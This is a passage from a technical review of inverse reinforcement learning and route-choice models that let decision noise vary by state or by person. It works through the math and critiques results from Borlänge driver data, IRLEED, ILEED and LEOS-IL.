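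For example, suppose that a starting state with μ = 1 and no state cost leads with equal probability to two states, both with v = 1. One has μ = 1, so its z is 0.37, and the other has μ = 3, so its z is 0.72. The exponent for the second is 3, and 0.72 cubed is 0.37, so the two terms are equal and v in the starting state is correctly 1. Without the exponent, the average of 0.37 and 0.72 would give v = 0.61. Dividing v by one fixed number in every state, instead of by μ, only moves the powers elsewhere in the equation.

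Tran and Mai (2023), in *Network-based Representations and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models for Multiple Discrete Choice Analysis*, arrive at the same powers in a model with rewards instead of costs, and call the system "highly nonlinear". An analyst can still solve it by repeatedly updating an initial guess of the values. If the network has no loops, this finishes after a fixed number of passes. If it has loops and there is no discounting, convergence isn't guaranteed. With discounting, Bui and colleagues' result guarantees that there is a unique solution and that the updates converge to it. Discounting already makes the equations nonlinear, so in that case a state-dependent temperature doesn't sacrifice a linear system.

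In a network with deterministic transitions, a single temperature μ makes the probability of a path depend only on its total reward, because the values of the intermediate states cancel. With a state-dependent μ(s), these values don't cancel, because each is divided by one temperature on arrival and another on departure. The path's probability then also depends on where along the path the rewards fall.

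Tran and Mai show this with a model of shoppers who choose one or two of three items. The model represents each choice as a path through a series of yes-or-no decisions. With one μ, a basket containing only the first item has a probability of 41%, whatever the order of the decisions. With different temperatures at different nodes, the probability is 28% in one order and 10% in the reverse order. Unlike the order of junctions on a driver's route, which the road determines, the order of a shopper's decisions may have to be invented by the analyst, and it then affects the predictions.

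The uncancelled values also complicate estimation. With one μ, *Equilibrium-Constrained Estimation of Recursive Logit Choice Models* turns maximum likelihood into a convex problem, so any local optimum is global. With μ(s), the problem is not convex in the weights, values and temperatures together. Even with the temperatures fixed, the reformulation may not be exact. The paper proves that it is exact if μ never rises from one state to the next, which could describe travellers who become more certain as they near their destination. But this condition forces μ to be constant around any loop, and most road networks contain many loops.

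These powers don't appear in the other two models. When β(s) multiplies the state cost, the product β(s) q(s) is itself a state cost, so the linear equation holds for any choice of β(s). This is further evidence that Lerner's β(s) acts on the reward and not on the noise. When β(s) applies only at the moment of choice, the values come from the ordinary Bellman equation, which is nonlinear but doesn't contain β(s).

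A person-specific temperature also keeps the equation linear. If person i has the same μᵢ in every state, every exponent is μᵢ/μᵢ = 1, and

zᵢ(s) = exp(−q(s)/μᵢ) Σ p(s′ | s) zᵢ(s′)

*Latent Kullback Leibler Control for Continuous-State Systems using Probabilistic Graphical Models* (2014) has a linear equation of this type, in which a constant α multiplies the state cost, as 1/μᵢ does here. Each person needs a separate solution because q(s)/μᵢ differs between people. Giving each of the 25 taxi drivers their own temperature would mean solving 25 times as many linear systems as with a single μ, but each system would be no harder to solve.

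## Learning how consistency varies across states

Transport researchers fitted a state-dependent temperature to real drivers seven years before Bui and colleagues did so in inverse reinforcement learning. In *A nested recursive logit model for route choice analysis*, Mai, Fosgerau and Frejinger (2015) gave every road segment its own temperature, μ, which applies to the driver's choice of the next segment. Their equations are the soft Bellman equation with μ(s) and no discounting. They wanted to stop the one-temperature model from predicting too much traffic on overlapping routes, not to measure how consistent drivers are.

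### Overlapping routes

In the earlier example of three equally good routes, the one-temperature model gives each a probability of one third, even though two of them share a road. If those two split just before the destination, we would expect about half the drivers to take the shared road and half the separate route.

Lowering μ at the end of the shared road raises the probability of taking the separate route. Suppose μ is 1 everywhere else. The two endings are equally good, so having a choice between them adds μ log 2 to the value of the shared road, and the probability of taking the separate route is 1/(1 + 2^μ). This is 33% at μ = 1 and 41% at μ = 0.5, and it approaches 50% as μ goes to zero.

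Here a low μ means that the two routes share most of what the analyst can't observe. For instance, a delivery van blocking the shared road delays drivers on both routes equally. A low μ doesn't mean that drivers find the last choice easy, and they still split evenly between the two endings.

Varying μ also changes what the model predicts when a road closes. Mai and colleagues give an example with six routes in two groups of three, with μ set to 0.5 where the first group divides, 0.8 where the second divides, and 1 elsewhere. Closing the most popular route, which is in the first group, raises the probability of each of the other two routes in that group by 151% and of each route in the second group by 93%. If μ were 1 everywhere, all five probabilities would rise by 81%.

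### Solving for the values

Mai and colleagues solve for the values by value iteration, which repeatedly updates an initial guess. This takes about 100 rounds when the initial guess is the solution of the linear one-temperature equation, compared with about 200 when the guess sets every z to 1.

The analyst has to repeat this for every set of weights the search tries. *A tutorial on recursive models for analyzing and predicting path choice behavior* (2019) warns that even a small slowdown in this inner step can add a lot to the total time. Mai and colleagues doubled the speed of estimation by running only 50 rounds early in the search, when rough values are good enough. The search also needs the slopes of the values with respect to the weights, which are easier to find because they satisfy linear equations once the values are known.

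Without discounting, loops can make the values infinite. Suppose a junction has one exit and two loops that lead back to it, and each lap gives a reward of −1. An agent that chooses evenly between the loops also gets an entropy bonus of μ log 2 per lap. At μ = 1 the bonus is 0.69, so each lap is a net loss. At μ = 2 it is 1.39, so the agent gains by circling forever, and value iteration raises the values without limit. With a state-dependent temperature, a high μ at one junction can cause this even if the rest of the network would not. The analyst can reduce the risk by starting the search with large penalties on every road.

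Even with one temperature, estimation often fails on networks with loops. *Equilibrium-Constrained Estimation of Recursive Logit Choice Models* reports 40 runs on each of 20 artificial networks with loops. The standard method produced a usable estimate in 36% of runs on average, and in 2.5% on the worst network. The paper's convex method, which solves for the weights and values together, succeeded in 95%.

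On the road network of Borlänge, Sweden, the standard method failed from its usual starting point. It succeeded when it started from weights that the convex method found on smaller networks, which had about 90% of the links removed. The final weights matched the 2015 one-temperature estimates to two decimal places.

The problem is no longer convex when μ varies, so the new method isn't guaranteed to find the best fit for μ(s). The paper recommends starting the fit from the one-temperature weights, but it reports no estimates of μ(s).

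### Estimates from Borlänge

Mai and colleagues used 1,832 car trips in Borlänge, with more than 37,000 choices of the next road segment. The network has 7,459 segments, far too many for each to have a separately estimated μ. They therefore made μ a function of the segment's features:

μ(s) = exp(ω · x(s))

The exponential keeps μ positive, and setting the weights ω to zero gives μ = 1 everywhere. The features x are the segment's travel time, the number of exits at its end, and its "link size", which measures how much traffic the analyst expects on it. Link size is large for segments that many plausible routes share.

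The researchers fitted a model with a single μ and a model with a state-dependent μ(s). They also fitted a version of each with link size in the reward, which corrects for overlap directly by penalising shared segments. The first three rows of the table give each learned penalty relative to the penalty for a unit of travel time.

| | One μ | μ(s) | One μ, link size in reward | μ(s), link size in reward |
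|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left turn | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| Each road segment | 0.16 | 0.14 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| U-turn | 1.79 | 1.80 | 1.48 | 1.54 |
| Log-likelihood | −6,303.9 | −6,187.9 | −6,045.6 | −5,952.0 |
| Loss per held-out trip | 3.392 | 3.336 | 3.252 | 3.204 |

The last row is the negative log probability of a held-out trip, averaged over 40 random splits of the data. Letting μ vary makes a typical held-out trip about 6% more probable. Adding link size, which corrects directly for overlap, to the reward of the one-temperature model makes such a trip 15% more probable, and letting μ vary as well adds another 5%.

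The relative penalties hardly depend on whether μ varies. Without link size in the reward, the penalty for each road segment falls by 16%, and the other two change by about 2% or less. In the toll and jam example, however, using one temperature reversed the order of the two values. Consistency may vary less in Borlänge, or the difference may arise because the three features can't distinguish a well-signed fork from a confusing interchange with the same number of exits.

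In the model with link size in the reward, each extra exit at a junction lowers μ by about 9%, so μ is 24% lower with five exits than with two. If μ measured difficulty, we would expect it to rise with the number of exits.

One possible explanation is that a lower μ reduces the entropy bonus at junctions with many exits. Knies and colleagues point out that their penalty for extra exits changes the level of a junction's value, while a segment-specific μ changes its shape. In a model without such a penalty, μ(s) may also correct the level.

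The fitted μ is also lower on segments with more expected traffic. This could reflect overlap between routes, but drivers may also know busy roads better and choose more consistently there. A segment's travel time has no clear effect on μ once the reward includes link size.

### Learning the reward and μ(s) together

Bui and colleagues extended the approach to general Markov decision processes, in which actions can have uncertain outcomes. The reward depends on weights θ and the temperature on weights ψ. For any θ and ψ, value iteration gives Q and V, and the log-likelihood of the demonstrations is

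L(θ, ψ) = Σ (Q(s, a) − V(s)) / μ(s)

where the sum runs over every recorded step. The algorithm then adjusts θ and ψ along the gradient.

To see how the choices determine μ(s), hold the action values fixed. The slope of one step's log-likelihood with respect to β(s) = 1/μ(s) is

Q(s, a) − Σ_b π(b | s) Q(s, b)

This is the value of the chosen action minus the model's predicted average. β(s) therefore rises in states where people choose better than the model predicts, and falls where they choose worse. At the busy junction in the earlier example, a model that starts with β = 1 predicts an average value of 1.76. The drivers' actual average is 1.32, so β falls to about 1/3. Because μ is a function of features, the drivers' choices at this junction also change μ at similar junctions. The full gradient has another term, because changing μ(s) changes the values of the states that lead to s.

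A smaller gap in reward between the exits would explain the drivers' choices equally well. To fit the model, Bui and colleagues first set ψ to zero and learn the reward with one temperature. They then adjust θ and ψ together, starting from that reward.

This order can preserve the mistakes of the one-temperature model. In the toll and jam example, the first phase finds rewards that reproduce the 88% and 68% success rates exactly but wrongly rank the toll above the jam. Because every choice rate matches, the slope with respect to ψ is zero and the second phase changes nothing. The algorithm can correct the ranking only if other data, such as direct choices between the toll and the jam, conflict with the first phase's reward.

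Bui and colleagues applied the method to two existing algorithms, maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning with a linear reward and one that represents the reward with a Gaussian process, which can fit nonlinear functions of the features.

### Tests on drivers and grid worlds

They tested the linear version on the same 1,832 Borlänge trips, using 80% for training and 20% for testing. (They call the drivers taxi drivers. Mai and colleagues refer only to trips by car, and Frejinger and Bierlaire (2006) to GPS data collected in the city.)

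| | One μ | μ(s) |
|---|---|---|
| Log-likelihood, training trips | −2,074.3 | −1,988.8 |
| Log-likelihood, test trips | −566.4 | −523.4 |
| Average matching | 87.6% | 89.3% |
| 90% matching | 63.5% | 67.1% |

Average matching is the share of a trip's distance that the predicted route matches, and 90% matching is the share of trips for which it matches at least 90% of the distance. The test set has about 366 trips. The higher log-likelihood makes a typical trip about 12% more probable, and the rise in 90% matching means that about 13 more trips reach that 90% threshold.

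These results come without any measure of spread, so we can't tell how much they would change with a different split. They are also not independent confirmation of the 2015 results. On a road network, where each turn leads to a known place, the two models are the same apart from discounting and the choice of features, and the trips are the same too. (The log-likelihoods in the two papers are on different levels, at about −1.5 and −3.4 per held-out trip, so only comparisons within each paper are meaningful.)

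The simulated tests used the *Objectworld* environment, a 32-by-32 grid with randomly placed objects that determine the reward. The algorithms received between 4 and 128 demonstrations of eight steps each, and the researchers repeated every test in eight random environments. They measured how much true reward the learned policy lost. With 16 or fewer demonstrations, the weighted versions lost less reward than the originals, by more than the standard errors. With more demonstrations, the advantage was small.

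In a simulated highway task, the weighted versions again did better on the training roads, especially with few demonstrations. On new roads, they did modestly better with discrete features and showed no clear difference with continuous ones.

Bui and colleagues don't report making the simulated demonstrators more consistent in some states than in others. The advantage may therefore come from the extra flexibility of μ(s), which could help a model imitate the demonstrator even when its reward is too simple. Their highway results suggest this, since the linear method with μ(s) generally did better than the original Gaussian process method even though the true reward was highly nonlinear.

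### The adversarial version

For tasks with continuous movements, such as controlling a simulated robot, Bui and colleagues adapted adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL). In this method, a classifier learns to distinguish demonstrated steps from the learner's own, while the learner changes its policy to make them harder to tell apart. The classifier's estimate of the probability that a step came from the demonstrator is

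D = exp(f) / (exp(f) + π(a | s))

where f is the learned reward, adjusted by a term that depends on the states before and after the step. The learner's training reward is log D − log(1 − D), which equals f − log π(a | s). This is the usual reward with an entropy bonus at μ = 1.

To let the temperature vary, the researchers multiply π in the classifier by exp(μ(s)). They write that the training reward then becomes f − μ(s) log π(a | s). But their formula actually gives

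f − μ(s) − log π(a | s)

The temperature is still 1 in every state, and μ(s) is only a penalty for being in state s. Raising π to the power μ(s) would have given the intended result.

If the code follows the printed formula, the AIRL experiments tested an extra penalty that depends on the state rather than a varying temperature. In the version where the reward depends only on the state, subtracting μ(s) gives another reward that depends only on the state, so the weighted method can represent only behaviour that the original can also represent.

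The researchers also adapted generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), which learns a policy without recovering a reward. They did this by weighting its entropy term directly. They tested both methods on two tasks that changed after training. In one, a simulated four-legged "ant" learned to run and then lost the use of its two front legs. In the other, a point had to reach a goal in a maze after a wall had moved. The table shows averages over five runs, and higher scores are better.

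| | Ant, original | Ant, weighted | Maze, original | Maze, weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAIL | 1.31 ± 7.67 | 14.29 ± 36.33 | −24.37 ± 11.82 | −7.40 ± 0.43 |
| AIRL | −15.79 ± 4.25 | −8.19 ± 4.54 | −28.75 ± 1.07 | −13.81 ± 1.19 |
| AIRL, state-only reward | 111.71 ± 18.35 | 298.09 ± 42.18 | −8.87 ± 0.79 | −8.82 ± 0.20 |

The weighted runs have a higher average in every pair, but the evidence is stronger for some pairs than for others. Weighting improved state-only AIRL greatly on the ant but hardly at all in the maze. The gain for GAIL on the ant is much smaller than the spread of the weighted runs.

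Results were also mixed on three tasks that did not change after training. Weighting raised AIRL's score on a two-legged walking task from 158 ± 22 to 1,562 ± 945 but made almost no difference on a reaching task.

In the maze, the state-only version learned its highest μ around the goal. Bui and colleagues interpret this as more random behaviour in areas with high rewards, but it is not obvious why the last few steps should be the hardest. In the printed formula, only the difference f − μ(s) affects behaviour, so a simpler possible explanation is that the high μ near the goal cancels part of a high f.

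### Checking whether μ(s) measures difficulty

Letting μ(s) vary can improve prediction without describing any real decision. Tran and Mai fitted their network model to two real datasets of jewelry and book purchases, and a varying μ improved the fit to both, including on held-out data. But the analyst invented the model's sequence of decisions, and shoppers may never have made those decisions one at a time. The improvement is therefore more likely to reflect similarities between baskets that share items than the difficulty of the decisions.

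The mix of drivers at each junction is a further complication. Bui and colleagues used one function μ(s) for everyone, but acknowledge that different demonstrators may need different ones. A shared μ(s) can be high at an easy junction only because most drivers who reach it are inconsistent, as in the earlier example of drivers A and B.

A better test would compare the fitted temperature with data not used in the fit, as Zhu and colleagues did with response times and confidence in strategic games. For drivers, an analyst could check whether the same person makes the same choice on repeated trips, and whether drivers more often turn back soon after junctions with a high μ. Repeated trips would also show whether a high μ comes from individual drivers changing their choices or from different drivers consistently choosing different roads.

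## Learning how consistency varies across people

If everyone shares a single μ(s), a junction can look difficult just because inconsistent drivers often use it. Giving each driver a separate level of consistency can correct this if the data show who made each trip. The methods in this section all need that information, but none needs anyone to rate the drivers in advance. They differ in whether a person's level can change from state to state, and in what they assume an inconsistent person does instead of the best action.

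### Early methods with one level per person

*VILD* (Tangkaratt, Han and colleagues, 2019) models people who know the right action but carry it out imprecisely. Each demonstrator picks an action from the optimal policy, such as a steering angle, and then performs a slightly different one. The errors are normally distributed, and the method learns the spread of each person's errors together with a maximum entropy reward. Unlike softmax mistakes, these errors don't depend on how much value they lose, so in this model a driver's steering is as unsteady beside a cliff as on an empty road.

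Enough noise can explain any recording, so the researchers penalised large noise spreads to keep the fit from degenerating. They also updated the reward more often with data from steadier demonstrators. With ten simulated demonstrators on a simulated running task, the method scored 4,559, compared with 1,244 for the best existing method and 1,848 without the preference for steadier demonstrators. It ranked the ten correctly by steadiness, but its estimates of the spread were less accurate for the least steady.

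*Joint Estimation of Expertise and Reward From Human Demonstrations* (Carreno-Medrano, Smith and Kulić, 2020) uses the soft Bellman model to estimate a person's reward weights and temperature together. The robot initially gives every combination of weights and temperature the same probability, then updates these probabilities with Bayes' rule after each demonstration. One version of the method considers a fixed list of combinations, which is quick but fails if none of them is close to the person's actual weights and temperature. The other searches a continuous range for the most probable combination.

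In simulations, the method's errors were on average about 100 times smaller than those of a robot that assumed the wrong preferences and expertise. This comparison shows how much wrong assumptions can increase error, but not how well the method separates a person's temperature from their reward. The robot also can't use what it learned from earlier people when it meets a new one.

### A β and a reward bias for each person

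Beliaev and Pedarsani's method, IRLEED, gives each person i an inverse temperature βᵢ and a bias εᵢ. Person i follows the soft Bellman policy for the reward weights θ + εᵢ instead of the shared weights θ.

The two parameters describe different kinds of error. Suppose the coast road is worth 1 more than the inland road, but a driver takes the inland road 98% of the time. No positive β can explain this, because a softmax chooser takes the better road more than half the time. With a bias, the driver can have β = 4 and simply believe that the inland road is worth 1 more. (The driver may also just want something different.)

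Maximum likelihood estimation adjusts θ, every εᵢ and every βᵢ together. The update for θ weights each person's mismatch by βᵢ, as explained earlier. The other two slopes are

∂L/∂εᵢ = βᵢ (f̃ᵢ − f̄ᵢ)

∂L/∂βᵢ = (θ + εᵢ) · (f̃ᵢ − f̄ᵢ)

where f̃ᵢ and f̄ᵢ are again the observed and predicted feature expectations. The first slope changes the person's bias until the predicted features match the observed ones. The second is the reward that the person earned minus the reward that the model predicts, both measured with the person's own biased weights. If the model does better than the person's demonstrations, βᵢ falls, and if it does worse, βᵢ rises.

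For example, suppose the model starts with β = 1 for drivers A and B, whose true βs are 4 and 0.5, and that neither has a bias. If they choose between two roads with rewards of 1 and 0, the model predicts that each driver will earn an average of 0.73 per choice. A earns 0.98, so A's β rises, and B earns 0.62, so B's β falls. The updates stop when the model predicts each driver's actual average.

The likelihood alone doesn't favour a shared reward, because the fit could set θ to zero and explain each person entirely with a separate bias εᵢ. Beliaev and Pedarsani prove that the true θ is among the weights with the highest likelihood, but they acknowledge that it isn't the only one and that they can't guarantee a better reward estimate than a pooled fit. They rely on the fitting procedure to keep the biases small. With linear rewards, they let θ converge before updating the biases and βs, and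 repeat this cycle only twice. With neural networks, they penalise large biases.

### Tests of IRLEED

The first tests used a grid world in which every square had its own reward. For each of 121 combinations of randomness and bias, the researchers generated five demonstrators, collected 40 trajectories from each, and repeated the test with 100 random seeds. IRLEED's policies earned 30.3% more reward on average than those from a pooled fit.

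This figure can't be credited to the βs alone. The advantage grew as the demonstrators' rewards became more biased, especially when their choices were not very random. Both methods could do well when choices were very random. In one example, biased demonstrators visited one corner of the grid too often, so the pooled fit gave that corner too high a reward. IRLEED corrected this.

The researchers then used two control tasks, balancing a pole on a cart and landing a simulated spacecraft, with three demonstrators each. They built IRLEED on inverse soft-Q learning (IQ), a method that learns one function to represent both the reward and the policy. The table gives the landing scores relative to the best of the three demonstrators, when the methods learned from recordings only.

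| How the demonstrators fell short | Pooled fit (IQ) | IRLEED |
|---|---|---|
| Random choices and biased values | 0.81 | 1.34 |
| Random choices only | 1.05 | 1.18 |
| Biased values only | 0.99 | 1.14 |
| Neither | 0.99 | 0.98 |

The second row comes closest to testing person-specific temperatures, because its demonstrators had no bias. IRLEED scored 12% more than the pooled fit there, compared with 65% more when the demonstrators had both problems. Even there, the fitted model could use biases, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the βs. The simulated demonstrators also followed IRLEED's formula for behaviour, which real people may not.

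The only human data came from two Atari games, *Space Invaders* and *Q\*bert*. One dataset recorded play by a trained program and the other play by skilled people. When IRLEED learned from both, it scored 910 in *Space Invaders* and 9,336 in *Q\*bert*, compared with 755 and 8,182 for the pooled fit, an average gain of 17%.

However, the researchers treated all the human players as one demonstrator, so the experiment did not test differences between people. The players were not unreliable either, since they had scored higher on average than the program in both games. Their recordings were hard to learn from because they came from screenshots of web browsers, with different colours and a different frame rate from the simulator. IRLEED may have learned to compensate for this mismatch rather than for the players' inconsistency.

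In a final simulated test, a one-legged robot learned from a good, a mediocre and a very poor policy for hopping. IRLEED did better than the pooled fit but worse than learning from the good policy alone. Beliaev and Pedarsani did not examine the learned rewards outside the grid world, so the better policies in these tests don't necessarily mean that IRLEED infers what people want more accurately.

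### A level for each person in each state

One βᵢ per person can't describe the chess players, because in some common positions the stronger players blundered more often than the weaker ones. Estimating a separate consistency level for every person in every state would allow for these reversals, but it would require 7.5 million estimates for the 25 taxi drivers and 300,000 road segments.

Beliaev, Shih and colleagues (2022), in *Imitation Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators*, reduced this number by describing states and people with short lists of numbers. Their method, ILEED, gives each state a vector f(s) of the skills it requires and each person a vector ωᵢ of the skills they have. The expertise level is

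ρ(s, i) = σ(f(s) · ωᵢ)

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + exp(−x)) keeps the result between 0 and 1.

Suppose one junction requires only skill at reading signs, with f = (2, 0), and another only skill at merging, with f = (0, 2). Driver C has ω = (1, −1) and driver D has ω = (−1, 1). C's level is then 0.88 at the first junction and 0.12 at the second, and D's are the reverse.

With n available actions, person i behaves according to

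πᵢ(a | s) = ρ π*(a | s) + (1 − ρ)/n

The person follows the optimal policy π* with probability ρ and otherwise picks any action at random. If each junction has two exits, C takes the right one 94% of the time at the first junction and 56% of the time at the second. C therefore gets both right on only 53% of trips, and so does D. A learner that copies C at the first junction and D at the second could get both right every time. ILEED can outperform all of its demonstrators in this way.

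ILEED learns the policy, the state vectors and the person vectors together by maximum likelihood. The researchers can also train the state vectors to predict what happens next, which may reveal more about how difficult each state is. (Recovering the right policy for certain requires further conditions on the state vectors.)

They tested ILEED on simulated grid worlds and on recordings of people controlling robots and playing chess endgames. It outperformed competing methods in 21 of 23 settings, by 7% on average and by up to 60%. Unlike IRLEED's Atari data, the human datasets identify separate demonstrators, so these results are better evidence that modelling differences between people helps. But ILEED is an imitation learning method, which copies behaviour without inferring a reward. The gains therefore don't show that it would help an analyst learn what people value.

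### Mistakes under a mixture and under a softmax

The mixture in ILEED makes all wrong actions equally likely, whereas a softmax makes worse actions less likely. Suppose a driver chooses between roads worth 10, 9 and 0, and takes the best one 80% of the time. Under the mixture, the driver takes each of the other two roads 10% of the time. Under a softmax, the driver takes the road worth 9 almost 20% of the time and the road worth 0 almost never.

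| Road | Mixture with ρ = 0.7 | Softmax with β = 1.39 |
|---|---|---|
| Worth 10 | 80% | 80% |
| Worth 9 | 10% | 20% |
| Worth 0 | 10% | less than 0.0001% |

The average loss per trip is 1.1 under the mixture and 0.2 under the softmax. The mixture also predicts the same error rate whether the best road is better by 0.1 or by 100, unless ρ changes with the state. In the lottery experiments, people made fewer errors as the value gap grew, even when the problems were complex, which favours the softmax.

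The mixture is less sensitive than the softmax to occasional lapses. Suppose the driver makes 100 trips and takes the best road 80 times, the middle road 19 times and the worst road once. The mixture's estimate of ρ is still 0.7, since it depends only on how often the driver takes the best road. The softmax's estimate of β falls from 1.39 to 0.90, and its predicted probability for the best road falls from 80% to 71%, because of the single trip on the worst road.

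The mixture has a more serious disadvantage for inverse reinforcement learning, because under it people's mistakes are no evidence of how much better one option is than another. Taking the second road 19 times and the third only once is evidence under a softmax that the second is much better, but under the mixture the difference is just chance.

When actions are continuous, ILEED divides the variance of the optimal policy by ρ, so a driver with ρ = 0.25 has twice the optimal policy's standard deviation in steering angle. Small errors are still more common than large ones.

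Beliaev and Pedarsani write that IRLEED reduces to ILEED if nobody has a bias and the analyst ignores how actions affect later states. This is only loosely true, because IRLEED uses a softmax with one β per person, while ILEED, the 2022 method, uses a mixture with an expertise level for each person and state. In the landing task, ILEED scored 0.85 when the demonstrators had biased values, below the pooled fit's 0.99. A biased person repeats the same mistakes, and a model that treats mistakes as random can't explain this.

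### Judging actions by who took them

*Imitating the Imperfect* (Pan, Lu and colleagues, 2026) models mistakes differently. Each of person i's recorded actions comes from the optimal policy with probability αᵢ, and otherwise from a weaker policy that everyone shares. The paper's method, LEOS-IL, estimates αᵢ for each person and, for each recorded action, the probability that it came from the optimal policy.

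The researchers get these scores by training a classifier to predict who took each action. Suppose there are two people with equal amounts of data, and their levels are 0.9 and 0.1. An action from the optimal policy has a 90% chance of coming from the first person, while an action from the weaker policy has only a 10% chance. If x is the score, the classifier should therefore predict the first person with probability

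0.9x + 0.1(1 − x)

A prediction of 82% then means a score of 0.9. The method works only if the two people have different levels. If their levels were the same, the classifier would predict 50% for every action, whatever its quality.

In practice the levels are also unknown. The algorithm starts with random levels, uses them to train the scores, sets each person's level to the share of their actions that score above 0.5, and repeats. Sometimes the levels all converge to nearly the same value. If their variance is below 0.0005, the algorithm starts again with new random levels.

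Even a successful fit doesn't identify which of the two policies is the good one, because swapping them and replacing every αᵢ with 1 − αᵢ explains the data equally well. Pan and colleagues resolve this by asking an expert to check the labels of five actions and reversing all the labels if most are wrong. Checking one action worked about as well in their tests. They attribute this to the scores being over 99% accurate, but accuracy was that high only when the demonstrators' levels differed widely, and it was 86% in the hardest task. At 86%, checking one randomly chosen action would give the wrong answer about 14% of the time, compared with about 2% for a majority of five.

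The tests used simulated walking, running and swimming, with six demonstrators who each supplied 5,000 actions. When the true levels ran from 0.1 to 0.9, the estimates were almost exact, with average errors below 0.004. In the harder test, the levels ran from 0.05 to 0.15, so about 90% of the data came from the weaker policy. The method still ranked the demonstrators correctly but overestimated all their levels. In the two-legged walking task, its estimates ran from 0.18 to 0.29.

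The harder test also shows why similar levels are a problem. With levels of 0.15 and 0.05, the classifier should predict the first person with probability 75% for a good action and 47% for a bad one. This range is much narrower than 90% to 10%, so small classifier errors cause large errors in the scores.

The rule for restarting has a related weakness. The six true levels in the harder test have a variance of 0.0012, not far above the threshold of 0.0005. If they had been evenly spaced from 0.07 to 0.13, their variance would have been 0.0004, and the algorithm would have rejected the correct answer.

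After this first stage, a learner practises in the simulator with a reward based on the scores. The algorithm also retrains the scores, treating the learner's own actions as bad examples and the highest-scoring recorded actions as good ones. In the walking task, the share of actions treated as good that came from the optimal policy rose from 43% to 92%. The table shows the final scores in the harder test.

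| Task | ILEED | Best other method without quality labels | LEOS-IL | Trained only on the good actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four-legged ant | 1,377 | 1,473 | 5,932 | 5,542 |
| Running | 3,768 | 3,976 | 7,335 | 9,194 |
| Swimming | 34 | 49 | 195 | 244 |
| Two-legged walking | 605 | 1,140 | 2,962 | 3,533 |

LEOS-IL's large advantage over ILEED suggests that it matters whether a model treats mistakes as random or as the product of a weaker policy. But the demonstrators fitted LEOS-IL's assumptions exactly, because the researchers created each one by mixing actions from a fully trained policy and a partly trained one. All six therefore made the same kinds of mistake, unlike real drivers, who have different bad habits.

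The researchers also used information an analyst wouldn't normally have. In the second stage, the algorithm treats a preset share of the recorded actions as good, and they set this share to the true average of 10%. On the ant task, raising the share to 20% cut the score from 5,932 to 1,757, while lowering it to 5% made almost no difference. As with β, it is safer to assume too little expertise than too much.

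### Ten correct choices out of ten

Estimating a level for each person leaves less data for each estimate. Suppose a driver chooses ten times between two roads with a known value gap of 1, and takes the better road every time. The likelihood is

(1 / (1 + exp(−β)))¹⁰

which rises towards 1 as β grows, so the maximum likelihood estimate of β is infinite. Yet a driver with β = 2 takes the better road 88% of the time and has a 28% chance of being right all ten times.

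This estimate causes problems when the analyst uses it to interpret new choices. An infinite β means that the driver never makes mistakes, so a single mistake would rule out the true reward. ILEED has the same problem even though ρ can't exceed 1, because ρ = 1 means that the person always follows the optimal policy.

The uniform prior that Carreno-Medrano and colleagues use doesn't solve this for an analyst who wants the single most probable temperature. Under that prior, the most probable temperature after ten correct choices is the lowest one the analyst allows. Averaging over the possible temperatures gives a less extreme estimate, but that estimate depends on the range the analyst chose.

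A shared prior uses other people's records to decide which values are plausible. For example, the analyst could assume that log βᵢ follows a normal distribution with mean m and standard deviation s across people, and estimate m and s from everyone's data. Each person's βᵢ then maximises

log-likelihood of person i's choices − (log βᵢ − m)² / (2s²)

The second term penalizes unusual values of βᵢ. This penalty rises without limit as βᵢ becomes very large, while the log-likelihood of ten correct choices can't rise above zero, so the estimate stays finite.

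Suppose the median β is 2 and s is 0.69, which puts about two-thirds of people between 1 and 4.

| Correct choices out of 10 | β from the person's own choices | β with the shared prior |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | infinite | 3.4 |
| 9 | 2.2 | 2.1 |
| 7 | 0.85 | 1.3 |
| 5 | 0 | 0.86 |

The prior also helps at the bottom of the table, where someone who is right only five times out of ten would otherwise get a β of 0 and the analyst would ignore everything they did. With the prior, if the driver with ten correct choices later makes a mistake, that mistake multiplies the odds against the true ranking of the roads by 30 instead of ruling the ranking out.

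The prior has less influence as data accumulate. A driver who is right 100 times out of 100 gets a β of 5.6. The prior works less well if the population has two distinct groups, such as professionals and learners, because it pulls members of both towards a middle value that describes few people. An analyst who knows which group each person belongs to can give each group its own m and s.

The analyst can learn s from how much people's scores vary. In this example, the average person is right 8.6 times out of 10. If everyone had the same β, luck alone would give the scores a standard deviation of about 1.1. With s at 0.69, it is about 1.5. The analyst can therefore measure how much people differ even when no individual's record is long enough to estimate that person's β reliably.

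To estimate m and s, the analyst should average over each person's possible βs rather than maximise over m, s and every β together. Joint maximisation can make s zero and give everyone the same β, which is the pooled fit again. None of the four methods above that fit several demonstrators together puts a shared prior of this kind on people's consistency levels, although ILEED shares its state vectors between people.

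### Demonstrators who improve with practice

IRLEED, ILEED and LEOS-IL all treat a person's behaviour as fixed during the recording. A driver who is new to a city gets better at choosing roads, so early trips may be worse evidence than later ones. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) is a purely theoretical analysis of what an observer can infer from someone who is still learning.

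In one of their models, β stays constant and the person's estimates of the rewards improve. At time t, the person chooses action a with probability

pₜ(a) ∝ exp(β R̂ₜ(a))

where R̂ₜ is the person's current estimate, which approaches the true reward over time. Suppose β is 4 and one road is worth 1 more than another. A new driver who thinks that the gap is only 0.1 takes the better road 60% of the time. This rises to 88% when the estimate reaches 0.5, and to 98% when it reaches 1.

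An analyst who assumes that the driver always knew the true gap would fit βs of 0.4, 2 and 4 to these three stages. This apparent β is the true β times the driver's estimated gap divided by the true gap, so it rises with practice even though the true β never changes. If the driver initially believes that the worse road is better, the apparent β starts negative, and a model in which β simply rises from zero would not fit.

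Practice also has to be counted separately for each state, because an experienced driver can still be a beginner at a new junction. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues extend the model to several states, they assume that a person's errors in a state depend on how often the person has been there.

Their second model assumes only that the learner has no regret, meaning that the average reward lost per choice, compared with always taking the best action, falls to zero over time. As with a perfectly consistent chooser, an observer can infer the best action but not how much better it is. The proof considers a learner who always takes the same action. This is optimal whether that action is the only one worth anything or all actions are equally good, so no amount of data can distinguish the two cases. Predicting the best action is easier. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, an observer who always copies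 the learner's previous action loses at most 1 more in total than the learner.

A learner who follows the softmax model reveals more. The observer can count how often the learner has taken each action and invert the softmax:

estimated gap between a and b = (1/β) log(N(a)/N(b))

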